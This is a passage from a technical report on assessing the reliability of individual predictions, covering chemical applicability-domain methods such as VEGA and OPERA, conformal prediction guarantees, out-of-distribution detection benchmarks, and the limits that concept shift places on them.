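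The radius is only a rough guide to density. A compound with a single neighbour at a distance of 1.7 gets a radius of 1.7, which is larger than the radius of 1.0 for the compound with three closer neighbours. Sahigara and colleagues also count the training compounds whose radius includes the new compound, which measures more directly how well the data support it.

They chose k by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the training compounds and checking how many of them the rule accepted. This procedure measures coverage but not errors, so by itself it would favour lenient rules. For that reason, they avoided needlessly high values of k. They report that k makes little difference unless it is very small, and suggest the cube root of the number of training compounds as a default.

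They tested the rule on a radial basis function network, the same type that Leonard, Kramer and Ungar used, that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in fish. The network was trained on 378 compounds and tested on 95. The results for several rules are below. Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the training average.

| Rule | Accepted, of 95 | Q² of accepted |
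|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95 | 0.797 |
| Range of each descriptor | 95 | 0.797 |
| Convex hull | 73 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 89 | 0.791 |
| One nearest-neighbour limit | 87 | 0.797 |
| Separate radii | 91 | 0.803 |
| Nearest-neighbour density estimate | 91 | 0.806 |
| Kernel density estimate, tuned width | 66 | 0.831 |

The convex hull rejected 22 compounds, and the predictions for the rest were slightly worse than those for the full test set. The rule with separate radii rejected only four compounds, whose average squared error was about 1.7 times that of the full test set. It rejected only one of the six test compounds with errors of more than two standard errors. The tuned kernel estimate rejected four of those six, but it rejected 29 compounds in all. No rule in the table uses the model's errors, so none tests local fit.

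### Adding local reliability

Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, added the local-fit criterion to the method. They shrink the radius of each training compound according to how well an ensemble of models predicts it. The new radius is the old one multiplied by

W = (1 − STD) × agreement

where STD is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions for the compound, and agreement is the share of the models that classify it correctly. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and eight of ten models are right, W is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a radius of 1.0 becomes 0.72. If all ten models make the same mistake, the radius falls to zero, although their standard deviation may be very low. Aniceto and colleagues call the result the reliability-density neighbourhood. A new compound has to be close to a training compound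 that the models predict well, so the rule applies both criteria.

They widen all the radii in steps and record when each new compound first falls inside one. This ranks the compounds, and they recommend letting the user choose the acceptable error rate instead of drawing a single boundary.

The method also needs a suitable distance, and the best descriptors for making a prediction are not necessarily the best for judging it. Aniceto and colleagues tested the method on drugs that the protein P-gp may carry out of cells. They first measured distance with the descriptors that their decision tree used, and took the radii from Sahigara and colleagues. The smallest domain already contained 92% of the validation compounds, and the tree was slightly less accurate inside it than overall. They got better results with 20 descriptors chosen to separate the classes among near neighbours.

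The anti-allergy drug pemirolast shows the benefit of including prediction errors. The ensemble's predictions for it had a standard deviation of only 0.03, which made them look very reliable, but they were consistently wrong. The reliability-density neighbourhood did not include pemirolast until it had expanded to cover about 70% of the compounds.

For a broader comparison, Aniceto and colleagues added data on mutations in bacteria (the Ames test) and on the inhibition of liver enzymes (CYP450). They split the test compounds for each model into two sets and scored the curves of accuracy against domain size. A low score means that accuracy falls steadily as the domain widens and that the two curves have similar shapes:

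| Method | P-gp | Ames | CYP450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-density neighbourhood | 4.40 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 2.79 | 1.92 | 2.85 |
| Separate radii, density only | 6.82 | 4.48 | 7.84 |
| Kernel density estimate | 8.14 | 9.26 | 13.00 |

Both density-only methods did much worse, which supports using the model's errors. But part of the improvement over the original radii came from widening them in smaller steps. The ensemble's standard deviation did better on P-gp, so the combined method isn't always best. Aniceto and colleagues also designed the score themselves, and it measures the shape of the curves, not how many errors remain at a given coverage.

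The agreement term probably overstates local fit somewhat, too. Each tree in the P-gp ensemble was trained on a random sample, drawn with replacement, that was 80% as large as the training set, so about 55% of the trees would have been trained on any given training compound. Counting only the trees that were not trained on that compound would give a fairer measure.

### VEGA and OPERA

Two free programs that regulators use, VEGA and OPERA, report both similarity to known molecules and accuracy on them. VEGA offers more than 100 models. According to Danieli, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *The VEGA Tool to Check the Applicability Domain Gives Greater Confidence*, it computes an applicability domain index from several components:

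- the similarity of the new molecule to the two or three most similar known ones;
- the model's errors on those molecules, both on average and at worst;
- concordance, which compares the new prediction with their measured values;
- checks for descriptors outside the training range and for rare or unknown molecular fragments.

Some models have further components. In general, an index above 0.85 is high, one from 0.75 to 0.85 is moderate, and one below 0.75 is low, but individual models can have their own cut-offs.

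Danieli and colleagues give no formula for combining the components, but they publish two examples from different models:

| | Trifluralin (a herbicide) | Diethyl(nitroso)amine (an industrial chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.975 | 0.773 |
| Average error on similar molecules | 0.486 | 0.452 |
| Largest error on them | 0.507 | 0.765 |
| Difference between the prediction and their measured values | 0.470 | 1.860 |
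| Fragment index | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Overall index | 1.000 | 0.309 |

The overall index can't be a plain average or product of these numbers, because trifluralin has an index of exactly 1 with a similarity of 0.975, so VEGA must convert at least some components before combining them. For diethyl(nitroso)amine, the index equals the similarity times the fragment index (0.773 × 0.4), but this may be a coincidence.

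The average errors on similar molecules are almost the same in both examples, so they don't explain the difference in the index. None of the molecules similar to diethyl(nitroso)amine contains its nitrosamine group, so good accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a molecule with that group. The prediction for diethyl(nitroso)amine was wrong by 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about three, while trifluralin's was wrong by 0.15. Danieli and colleagues take the larger error as confirmation of the low index, although it is hardly more than the average error on the similar molecules. The missing group therefore did not make the prediction much worse than those errors suggested.

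The wider test used an index calculated from training compounds only and applied it to compounds the models had not seen. Predictions with a high index were more accurate for most models. The exceptions were mainly models with very few test compounds, often fewer than ten.

The US Environmental Protection Agency developed OPERA, which Mansouri, Grulke and colleagues (2018), in *OPERA models for predicting physicochemical properties and environmental fate endpoints*, describe. Its models predict a molecule's property from those of its nearest neighbours, and its reliability report has three parts. The global domain uses the molecule's leverage,

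h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x lists the molecule's descriptors and X contains those of the training compounds. The molecule is outside the domain if h exceeds 3p/n, for p descriptors and n training compounds. This limit is three times the average leverage of the training compounds. As with the Mahalanobis distance, a gap in the middle of the data would go unnoticed, so OPERA also computes a local index from the similarity to the five nearest training compounds. It runs from 0 to 1 and has cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6:

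| Global domain | Local index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Below 0.4 | Possibly unreliable |
| Outside | 0.4–0.6 | Average reliability, at the edge of the data |
| Outside | Above 0.6 | Can be trusted |
| Inside | 0.4–0.6 | Use with caution, in a gap in the data |
| Inside | Above 0.6 | Reliable |

The published guide has no entry for a molecule that is inside the global domain but has a local index below 0.4, although a large gap would put a molecule in this category. The other entries imply that a user should not rely on a prediction for such a molecule.

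The third part, the confidence level, measures local fit by the model's accuracy on the same five neighbours, with closer ones counting more. OPERA predicts each neighbour without using that neighbour's own measured value, which avoids the problem with training residuals. Mansouri and colleagues describe the calculation in words and give no cut-off. Way2Drug, a website for predicting the effects of molecules, has a more explicit rule. It divides the model's typical error on the three nearest training compounds by its typical error on the whole training set, so a ratio of 1.5 means the typical error is 50% larger in that region.

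Mansouri and colleagues illustrate OPERA's report with its model of logP, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol than in water. The flame retardant BDE-150 was outside the global domain but had a local index of 0.62 and a confidence level of 0.78, so its prediction seemed usable. Irganox 1010 had a local index of 0.11, a confidence level of 0.2 and a predicted logP of 7.25. The database had listed a measured value of 1.3, but they removed it as an outlier and suspect that the prediction of 7.25 is too low. The example shows that the index can detect a lack of neighbours, but it can't show how wrong the prediction was because there is no trusted measurement.

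OPERA has since grown. *Experimental Determination of Air/Water Partition Coefficients for 21 Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* used version 2.9 and still describes it as having a leverage-based global domain and a five-neighbour local index.

Predictions inside stricter domains tend to have lower error rates. *Comparison of seven in silico tools* found that when the tools estimated toxicity to water fleas, VEGA performed best and left the most chemicals outside its domain or without a prediction. A user can't tell from this whether VEGA has better models or makes predictions only for easier chemicals.

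### What conformal prediction promises

The cut-offs in VEGA and OPERA come from experience and have no stated error rate. Conformal prediction provides an error rate. In its simplest form, the developer measures the model's errors on 99 held-out molecules and sorts them by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8, each new prediction gets an interval extending 0.8 either side of it. If the new molecule comes from the same process as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the interval contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and does not require smoothness.

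The 90% is an average over inputs. In the earlier example of 960 ordinary patients and 40 patients with a rare condition, intervals would meet the target exactly if they contained the truth for 92% of the ordinary patients and only 42% of those with the rare condition.

Reliability scores can make the intervals more informative. The developer divides each held-out error by the model's average error on that molecule's neighbours, then sorts these ratios instead. If the 90th smallest of 99 ratios is 2.5, a new molecule whose neighbours have an average error of 0.2 gets an interval of ±0.5, while one whose neighbours have an average error of 0.6 gets ±1.5. The developer must choose the neighbours and calculate their errors without using the 99 held-out molecules. The 90% guarantee then still holds, but only on average across molecules, even though the interval's width now depends on local fit.

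For classification, the method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. A set with both "toxic" and "harmless" contains the correct label but doesn't help with a decision. *Increasing Accessibility of Bayesian Network-Based Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation Potency Assessment* describes Skin Doctor CP, a conformal model for skin allergies that returns only predictions that meet reliability thresholds, which users can adjust.

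When a model refuses cases in this way, users can easily mistake the guaranteed error rate for the error rate among its definite answers. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 900 of 1,000 molecules, and 500 of the sets contain both labels. Those 500 can't be wrong, so all 100 errors fall among the other 500. A user who acts only on definite answers then has an error rate of 20%, not 10%. The binomial limit avoids this problem because it applies to the error rate among accepted predictions.

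### Why no method can promise this at every input

A doctor would prefer a 90% guarantee for the individual patient. In *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever process produced the data, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly.

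A finite sample can't rule out an exception around one particular input. If only one patient in a million falls inside a small region, a sample of 1,000 patients will miss that region 99.9% of the time, so the data look the same whether the answers there are ordinary or completely different. A method whose guarantee holds in both cases has to allow for any answer there. The same argument applies to every other small region.

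One might settle for a guarantee for larger groups. In *The Limits of Distribution-free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) asked for 90% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. A crude solution is to use ordinary conformal intervals at 99.5%. Only 0.5% of all intervals then miss the truth, and even if every miss fell in one group of 5%, that group's miss rate would be 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The intervals are likely to be very wide because the guarantee must hold for the worst group anyone could define.

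### Guarantees for chosen groups and neighbourhoods

The problem becomes manageable if the user names the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can calibrate each one separately. For the 40 patients with a rare condition, the developer would use the 37th smallest error in that group as the width for a 90% interval. Very small groups remain a problem because the method needs at least nine held-out examples per group for a finite 90% interval, and at least 99 for a 99% interval.

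Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extended this to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 65. Their method fits a cut-off on the errors that varies with the input, so that the guarantee holds in all the listed groups at once. The user can also list weightings, for example one that counts molecules less the further they are from a chosen compound. The guarantee then applies to a weighted average over that compound's neighbourhood. For a limited list of groups or weightings, the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. For much richer collections, Gibbs and colleagues estimate how far the actual rate may fall short of the guaranteed one.

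A developer could group molecules by bands of each density and local-fit score, such as those with few neighbours or those in regions of large error, and require 90% coverage in every band. Poorly supported predictions would then get wider intervals if their errors were larger, and high coverage for well-supported predictions could no longer make up for low coverage among poorly supported ones. The guarantee would still apply to a band or neighbourhood as a whole, and an individual molecule within it may be an exception.

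### Pointwise confidence under a smoothness assumption

A guarantee at a single input requires an assumption that rules out such exceptions. Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner examined which assumptions are enough for a yes-or-no classifier in *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees* (2021). They want a score that, with high probability, never exceeds the true chance that a label is correct. A score of zero everywhere would satisfy this, so they also require the score to be reasonably close to the true chance for many inputs.

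One can assume that some rule in a known family is perfectly accurate. A label then gets a confidence of 1 if every rule that fits the training data agrees on it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a substance is toxic above some unknown dose, and the training data show no harm up to 3 units and harm from 5 units. The remaining rules agree up to 3 and from 5, so only doses in between get a confidence of 0. But this approach fails for some families. If each rule marks exactly one input as toxic, and every training example is harmless, any unseen input might be the toxic one.

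Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the family has a small but non-zero error, no useful score can carry the guarantee for every input, even when inputs with zero probability don't count.

Smoothness is enough. They assume that the probability of a positive label changes by at most λ per unit of distance, much like the assumption behind the error bound. Their algorithm divides the inputs into a grid of cells with sides of length r and calculates the share of positive examples in each cell. For a positive label, the score is

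share of positives − allowance for sampling − λ × r × √2

The sampling allowance shrinks as the cell gains data, so it represents density. The last term allows for variation in the truth within the cell. The published score formula swaps the two labels, and its √2 is large enough only for one or two features. If the model predicts "positive" throughout the cell, the share of positives is also its accuracy there, and the score combines local fit with density.

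Suppose there are two features, scaled from 0 to 1, with λ = 1 and r = 0.1. The smoothness term is then 0.14. Of a million training examples, 10,000 fall in the cell, and 95% of them are positive. At 95% confidence, the published sampling allowance is 0.35, which leaves a score of 0.46. That allowance is larger than necessary, because applying the same type of inequality directly to the 10,000 labels in the cell gives an allowance of 0.014 and a score of about 0.8. With 100 examples in the cell, the direct calculation would give an allowance of 0.14 and a score of 0.67.

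The achievable confidence can vary greatly within one data set. In an example from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, half of the probability lies in a small, crowded cube and the other half is spread over widely separated points. Each input has a fixed label, and the smoothness assumption implies that all inputs in the cube share the same one. A single labelled example from the cube therefore determines the label of every input in it, while the label of one distant point gives no information about the others. No classifier can predict the distant points more reliably without more data or a stronger assumption.

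Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their scores approach the true chance for most inputs as the training set grows. But the amount of data required rises steeply with the number of features. With ten features instead of two, the same grid would have ten billion cells, almost all of them empty even with a million examples. An empty cell never scores above zero, so the guarantee holds there but doesn't justify accepting a prediction. The user also has to supply λ, which is as hard to find as the constant L_g in the error bound.

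## What do the criteria miss on out-of-distribution inputs?

The guarantees in the last section assume that new inputs come from the same process as the held-out data. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different process, and might be a photograph of an object the classifier has never seen, a scan from another hospital, or a patient at the same hospital after a change in treatment. The criteria can go wrong in three ways. An input unlike anything in the training data may get a good density score. An input may get a bad density score even though the model's prediction is right. The prediction may also be wrong even though the training data contain many similar inputs, all predicted correctly.

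### Nearest neighbours that are not similar

The density criterion needs neighbours that resemble the new input, and these become scarce as the number of features grows. Suppose the training data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a smaller cube around the new input has to hold 1% of them. With d features, each side of the smaller cube must be 0.01^(1/d) long:

| Features | Side of a cube that holds 1% of the data |
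|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

If one of ten features is age, and patients are between 20 and 90, this neighbourhood spans 44 years. With 100 features, it spans 67 years. Patients in a much smaller cube would be more alike, but the cube would almost always be empty, like the grid cells in the last section.

With more features, distances also become more alike, as in the earlier example of small colour photographs. With 100 independent features and 10,000 training examples, the nearest example is typically about 3.2 away and the farthest about 4.9. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that, for any fixed number of examples, the farthest becomes hardly farther away than the nearest if the spread of the distances, relative to their average, shrinks to zero as features are added.

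Independent features are an extreme case. If 100 measurements all depend on two underlying quantities, the data lie on a two-dimensional surface, and distances can vary about as much as they would with two features. Distances also remain informative when the data form well-separated clusters, because examples in an input's own cluster are much closer to it than the rest.

Extra features can make an unfamiliar input easier to detect if it differs in many of them. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance from the centre of the data then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a new kind of input is shifted by one standard deviation in every feature, its squared distance averages 200. Almost no familiar input is that far out, although no single feature looks unusual.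 But an input that is shifted by five standard deviations in one feature, and ordinary in the other 99, has a squared distance of about 124. About one familiar input in 20 is at least that far out, so its distance would hardly stand out. Checking that one feature would detect the input, because fewer than one in a million familiar inputs have such an extreme value.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

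A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs, and many such models can estimate a new input's probability density, called its likelihood. Applying the density criterion with this likelihood alone can fail, because unfamiliar inputs sometimes receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick and colleagues, reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's analysis shows that this would happen for one class of models whatever their parameter values. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models capture low-level statistics of the images, not what the images show. They add that other measures and modified training can detect unfamiliar images.

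Examples can be rare where density is high. If examples have 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of them lie about 10 from the centre, and practically none lie within 5. This is because the region near the centre has very little volume, even though the density at the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at a typical example.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness. The centre is about 10 from a typical training example, while two training examples are about 14 apart. By this measure, an input at the centre therefore seems more familiar than the training examples, much as the grey square was closer to both striped images than they were to each other. Photographs of house numbers may get their high likelihoods in a similar way, since they tend to have little contrast.

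One remedy is to test whether an input is typical, flagging it if its density is unusually high or low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that different notions of typicality can lead to very different results and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

Density also depends on the units. Suppose the natural logarithm of a blood marker follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

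| Value of the marker | Density on the log scale | Density on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

A marker value of 1 has a higher density than 0.37 on the log scale but a lower density on the original scale, even though the patients are the same and either scale is a legitimate way to record the marker. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model can't guarantee the detection of unusual inputs, because a suitable change of coordinates can make the density at any given input high or low. Anyone using the density criterion therefore has to justify the choice of scale as well as the choice of distance.

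A ratio of two densities avoids this problem. Changing the coordinates multiplies the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same factor, which cancels. But computing the ratio requires knowing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, and ranking inputs by that density gives an AUC of 0.86. Ranking them by value alone gives 0.92, the best possible, but a user would have to know in advance that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger to choose that ranking.

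### Nearest-neighbour detectors in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection usually set the score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. That share would be 95% for a score unrelated to familiarity and zero for a perfect one.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to recognise types of food and then showed them other foods (near), non-food objects such as glass and stones (far), ordinary photographs (extreme), and simulated faults such as corrupted data (synthetic). Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, used ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An earlier project had failed to assign 2,597 of its 50,000 validation images to any class. Annotators went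 through these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that the original label called an electric ray. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted:

| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Network's top probability | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting machine, near | 43.8% | 68.8% | 35.7% |
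| Sorting machine, far | 33.6% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| Sorting machine, extreme | 18.9% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Sorting machine, synthetic | 20.3% | 62.4% | 0.4% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images, eight networks | 75.3–91.5% | 70.5–85.8% | 64.4–80.2% |

Nearest neighbours did much better than the top probability on the sorting-machine images, but worse on the ImageNet images for seven of the eight networks. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that images taken under controlled conditions, with one object against a plain background, give the network more orderly representations, which favours scores based on distance. The ImageNet images were also chosen from those that people had mistaken for one of the known classes, so they closely resemble the training data and are hard to recognise as unfamiliar.

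Even the better results may not be good enough in practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 objects on a conveyor are foreign. At its detection rate for far objects, the nearest-neighbour score would remove about seven of them, along with 50 pieces of good food. Krumpl and colleagues consider losing 5% of good items unacceptable in most applications and recommend accepting 99%, but the score then lets through 57.9% of the far objects. Some mistakes were also obvious. The best detector overall, which uses activations from several layers, accepted 90.6% of wood pellets when the familiar objects were almonds.

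Other comparisons also found that the ranking of detectors depends on the data and the network. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that one detector excelled on inputs far from the training data but did poorly on inputs similar to it, while others did the reverse. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared Mahalanobis distances across many pretrained networks and found that the results depended on the network's representation. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that detection improves with larger pretrained networks, and cites work in which simple nearest-neighbour scores were competitive.

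Some of the reported failures come from faults in the benchmarks. Many sets of supposedly unfamiliar images contain objects from the training classes, and detectors are penalized for correctly accepting them. On one set of animal and plant images, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detector accepted 40.2% of the full set but only 15.1% of a sample from which people had removed such images.

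*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a more serious fault in a test on scanned documents. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on memos, and the examples used to define "familiar" still included them. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.634, and another detector scored 0.326, far worse than chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the figures rose to 0.924 and 0.911. The density criterion had worked correctly in the first test, since the training data did contain examples similar to the memos being tested.

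### Correct predictions that the density criterion refuses

Suppose a model learns to predict the dose of a medicine from data on children who weigh 10 to 40 kg, and the rule it learns is 5 mg per kg. For a patient who weighs 60 kg, it predicts 300 mg. No training example is close, so the prediction fails the density criterion. If the rule holds at every weight, 300 mg is correct. If doctors never give more than 250 mg, the prediction is 50 mg too high. The cap changes the dose only for patients above 50 kg, so the training data, the model and the density score are the same in both cases.

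The error bound from the start of this report gives the same result. If the model equals the true function everywhere, its error never changes, so the constant in the bound is zero and the bound guarantees a perfect prediction at any distance from the training examples. But those examples can't show that the constant stays at zero beyond them. Someone who knows how the medicine works might be able to show this, and could then sensibly overrule the density criterion.

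How often we refuse correct predictions depends on how we draw the boundary of the training data. With 1,000 training examples and 100 independent features, about 18% of ordinary new inputs fall outside the training range in at least one feature. The convex hull is a stricter boundary than these ranges. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and argue that with more than 100 dimensions, practically every new input is outside it.

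They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives only a rough estimate for any particular d, but the threshold rises steeply, from about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions to about 11 trillion in 100.

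One might expect real images to behave better, especially after a network has turned them into representations. Balestriero and colleagues took representations of 512 numbers from a pretrained network, picked some of these numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Numbers used | Handwritten digits | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
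| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The ImageNet figures are for a million training images. These networks still classify test images accurately, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is weak evidence about whether a prediction will be right.

They also show that it doesn't help if the data depend on only a few underlying quantities. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curve can bend through many dimensions. For example, suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1. A new point on the circle is at most about 0.003 from a training point, but it is outside their hull unless it coincides with one. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, although it is 1 unit from every training point.

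The result doesn't count against the density criterion, because a point can be outside the hull and still close to the data. The new point on the circle is an example, while the centre is inside the hull but far from all the data. The test images in the table came from the same collections as the training images, and most of them probably had reasonably close neighbours. The networks' accuracy on them shows that predictions outside the hull can be good, but doesn't show that predictions far from all the data are good.

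Other work supports this narrower reading. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classifiers have to extrapolate, even with 64 features, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited", since images occupy a bounded region. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary, so new inputs tend to fall outside the hull even when the process that generates them hasn't changed. In a 100-dimensional cube, 87% of the volume is within 1% of a side's length from a face. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), checking whether a new point lies inside the hull is useless when there are more features than training examples, because it almost never does.

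This matters in practice for software that searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the cheapest recipe that meets a quality target. Without a limit, the search tends to find inputs where the model's prediction is better than the true outcome. Some developers therefore confine the search to the convex hull of the training data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) suggests that this may be too conservative, given the findings of Balestriero and colleagues, and considers an enlarged hull.

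### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue more generally that a detector based on a classifier's representations tests whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, when it should test whether a different process produced the input. A better distance measure or a larger network would not fix this mismatch.

Their clearest example is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on dogs. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it didn't need them to tell cats from vehicles. Its representations of dogs therefore overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, a problem called feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Missing these inputs is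 especially bad for a user because every label the network can give a dog is wrong.

Even when the representation contains the difference, irrelevant features can hide it, as in the example with one unusual feature out of 100. Li and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions of the representation to keep, and measured distance only along those directions. This raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which inputs will arrive can't choose them in advance.

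They also trained a classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar representations, and treated its error as the lowest that any method using those representations could achieve. For a very large network trained on images from the internet, that error was still more than 5% on the hardest set. But the classifier was linear, so a more flexible one might get below the limit they propose.

Several proposed remedies have drawbacks. For example, training the network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by over ten percentage points on familiar classes in altered conditions, such as noisy images. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to give the same answer despite such changes, and build it to do so, so flagging every changed input works against that aim.

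Another remedy is to measure the uncertainty in the model's parameters. Like the variance in RUE, this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs don't become less likely to arrive. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data.

Balachandran replies directly to this critique, as a complement rather than a rebuttal. The fault with the memos could be removed, whereas Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains when the benchmark is sound. Balachandran's corrected tests support their critique. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could identify that class with an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

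Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar gap with models that compare images with text. They scored each image by how well it matched the names of the 1,000 known classes compared with a list of other names. When the list contained the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the score accepted only 14% of the images of those objects on average. With names proposed by a language model, it accepted 59%. The models could distinguish the images well enough, but the score needed the right names for the unfamiliar objects.

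The critique only partly applies to judging a single prediction. The density criterion tests whether similar examples exist, which matters even when it doesn't show where the input came from. A patient transferred from another hospital comes from a different process but may have many close neighbours and get a correct prediction. If a patient from the usual process has a very rare combination of results, there may be no neighbours, and the criterion correctly rules out trusting the prediction. The problem with the dogs remains, because if the similarity measure leaves out the features that make an input different, the neighbours it finds are not similar in the way that matters.

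### Why old data can't reveal a concept shift

Under concept shift, the correct answers change while the inputs look the same. Improving the similarity measure can't help with this. Let s(x, f, D) be any reliability score computed from the new input x, the model f and the old data D. Suppose the relation between inputs and answers changes overnight, and the same input x arrives the day before and the day after. Since x, f and D are identical on both days, the score is too. We would therefore accept or reject both predictions at any threshold, even if the change made the second one wrong.

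The argument doesn't depend on how s works, so it applies to nearest neighbours, gradients, ensembles and the guarantees in the last section. It also applies to a system that monitors thousands of inputs for signs of change, because if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of scores.

For example, suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each month, 200 patients arrive with a certain pattern of test results, and the model predicts sepsis for all of them. Doctors decide on treatment after these tests, so the model's inputs don't include it. Of the patients who get antibiotics at once, 12.5% develop sepsis, compared with 87.5% of the others. The hospital used to treat one in ten of these patients at once, and now it treats nine in ten:

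| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated at once | 20 | 180 |
| Developed sepsis | 160 | 40 |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy on similar patients in the old records | 80% | 80% |
| Number of similar patients in the old records | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Local fit and density, in the last two rows, are as good as before, although the model is now wrong about four patients in five.

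A policy change may also affect the inputs, for example if doctors start ordering more tests, and a density score may then change. But how much the score changes has no fixed relation to how much the answers change. The score could change a lot while the model is still accurate, or not at all when the model has become useless.

For their distrust measures, Shahbazi and Asudeh explicitly assume that each new case comes from the same distribution as the old data. They illustrate the measures with a judge who has to decide on bail and sees a model's prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend. If a new support programme halved reoffending, each defendant's distrust value would stay the same, and a judge reassured by a low value would be relying on records from before the programme.

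### Hidden causes and misleading features

A change in something the data don't record can cause a concept shift, even if the body and the world work just as they did before. Suppose patients have a 5% risk of bleeding, or 50% if they take a certain drug, and nobody records who takes it. If 10% of them take it, the risk among patients with identical records is 9.5%. If the share rises to 60%, the risk becomes 32%. The drug's effect and the recorded features haven't changed, but the correct prediction has more than tripled.

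Predictions can also fail when the true relation stays the same, because the model learned a feature that merely accompanied the answer. Suppose 1,000 training X-rays carry a mark from a portable machine, and 950 of these show pneumonia because the hospital used that machine for its sickest patients. A model that relies on the mark is right on 95% of them. Another hospital uses portable machines for everyone, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia for every patient there and is right 10% of the time.

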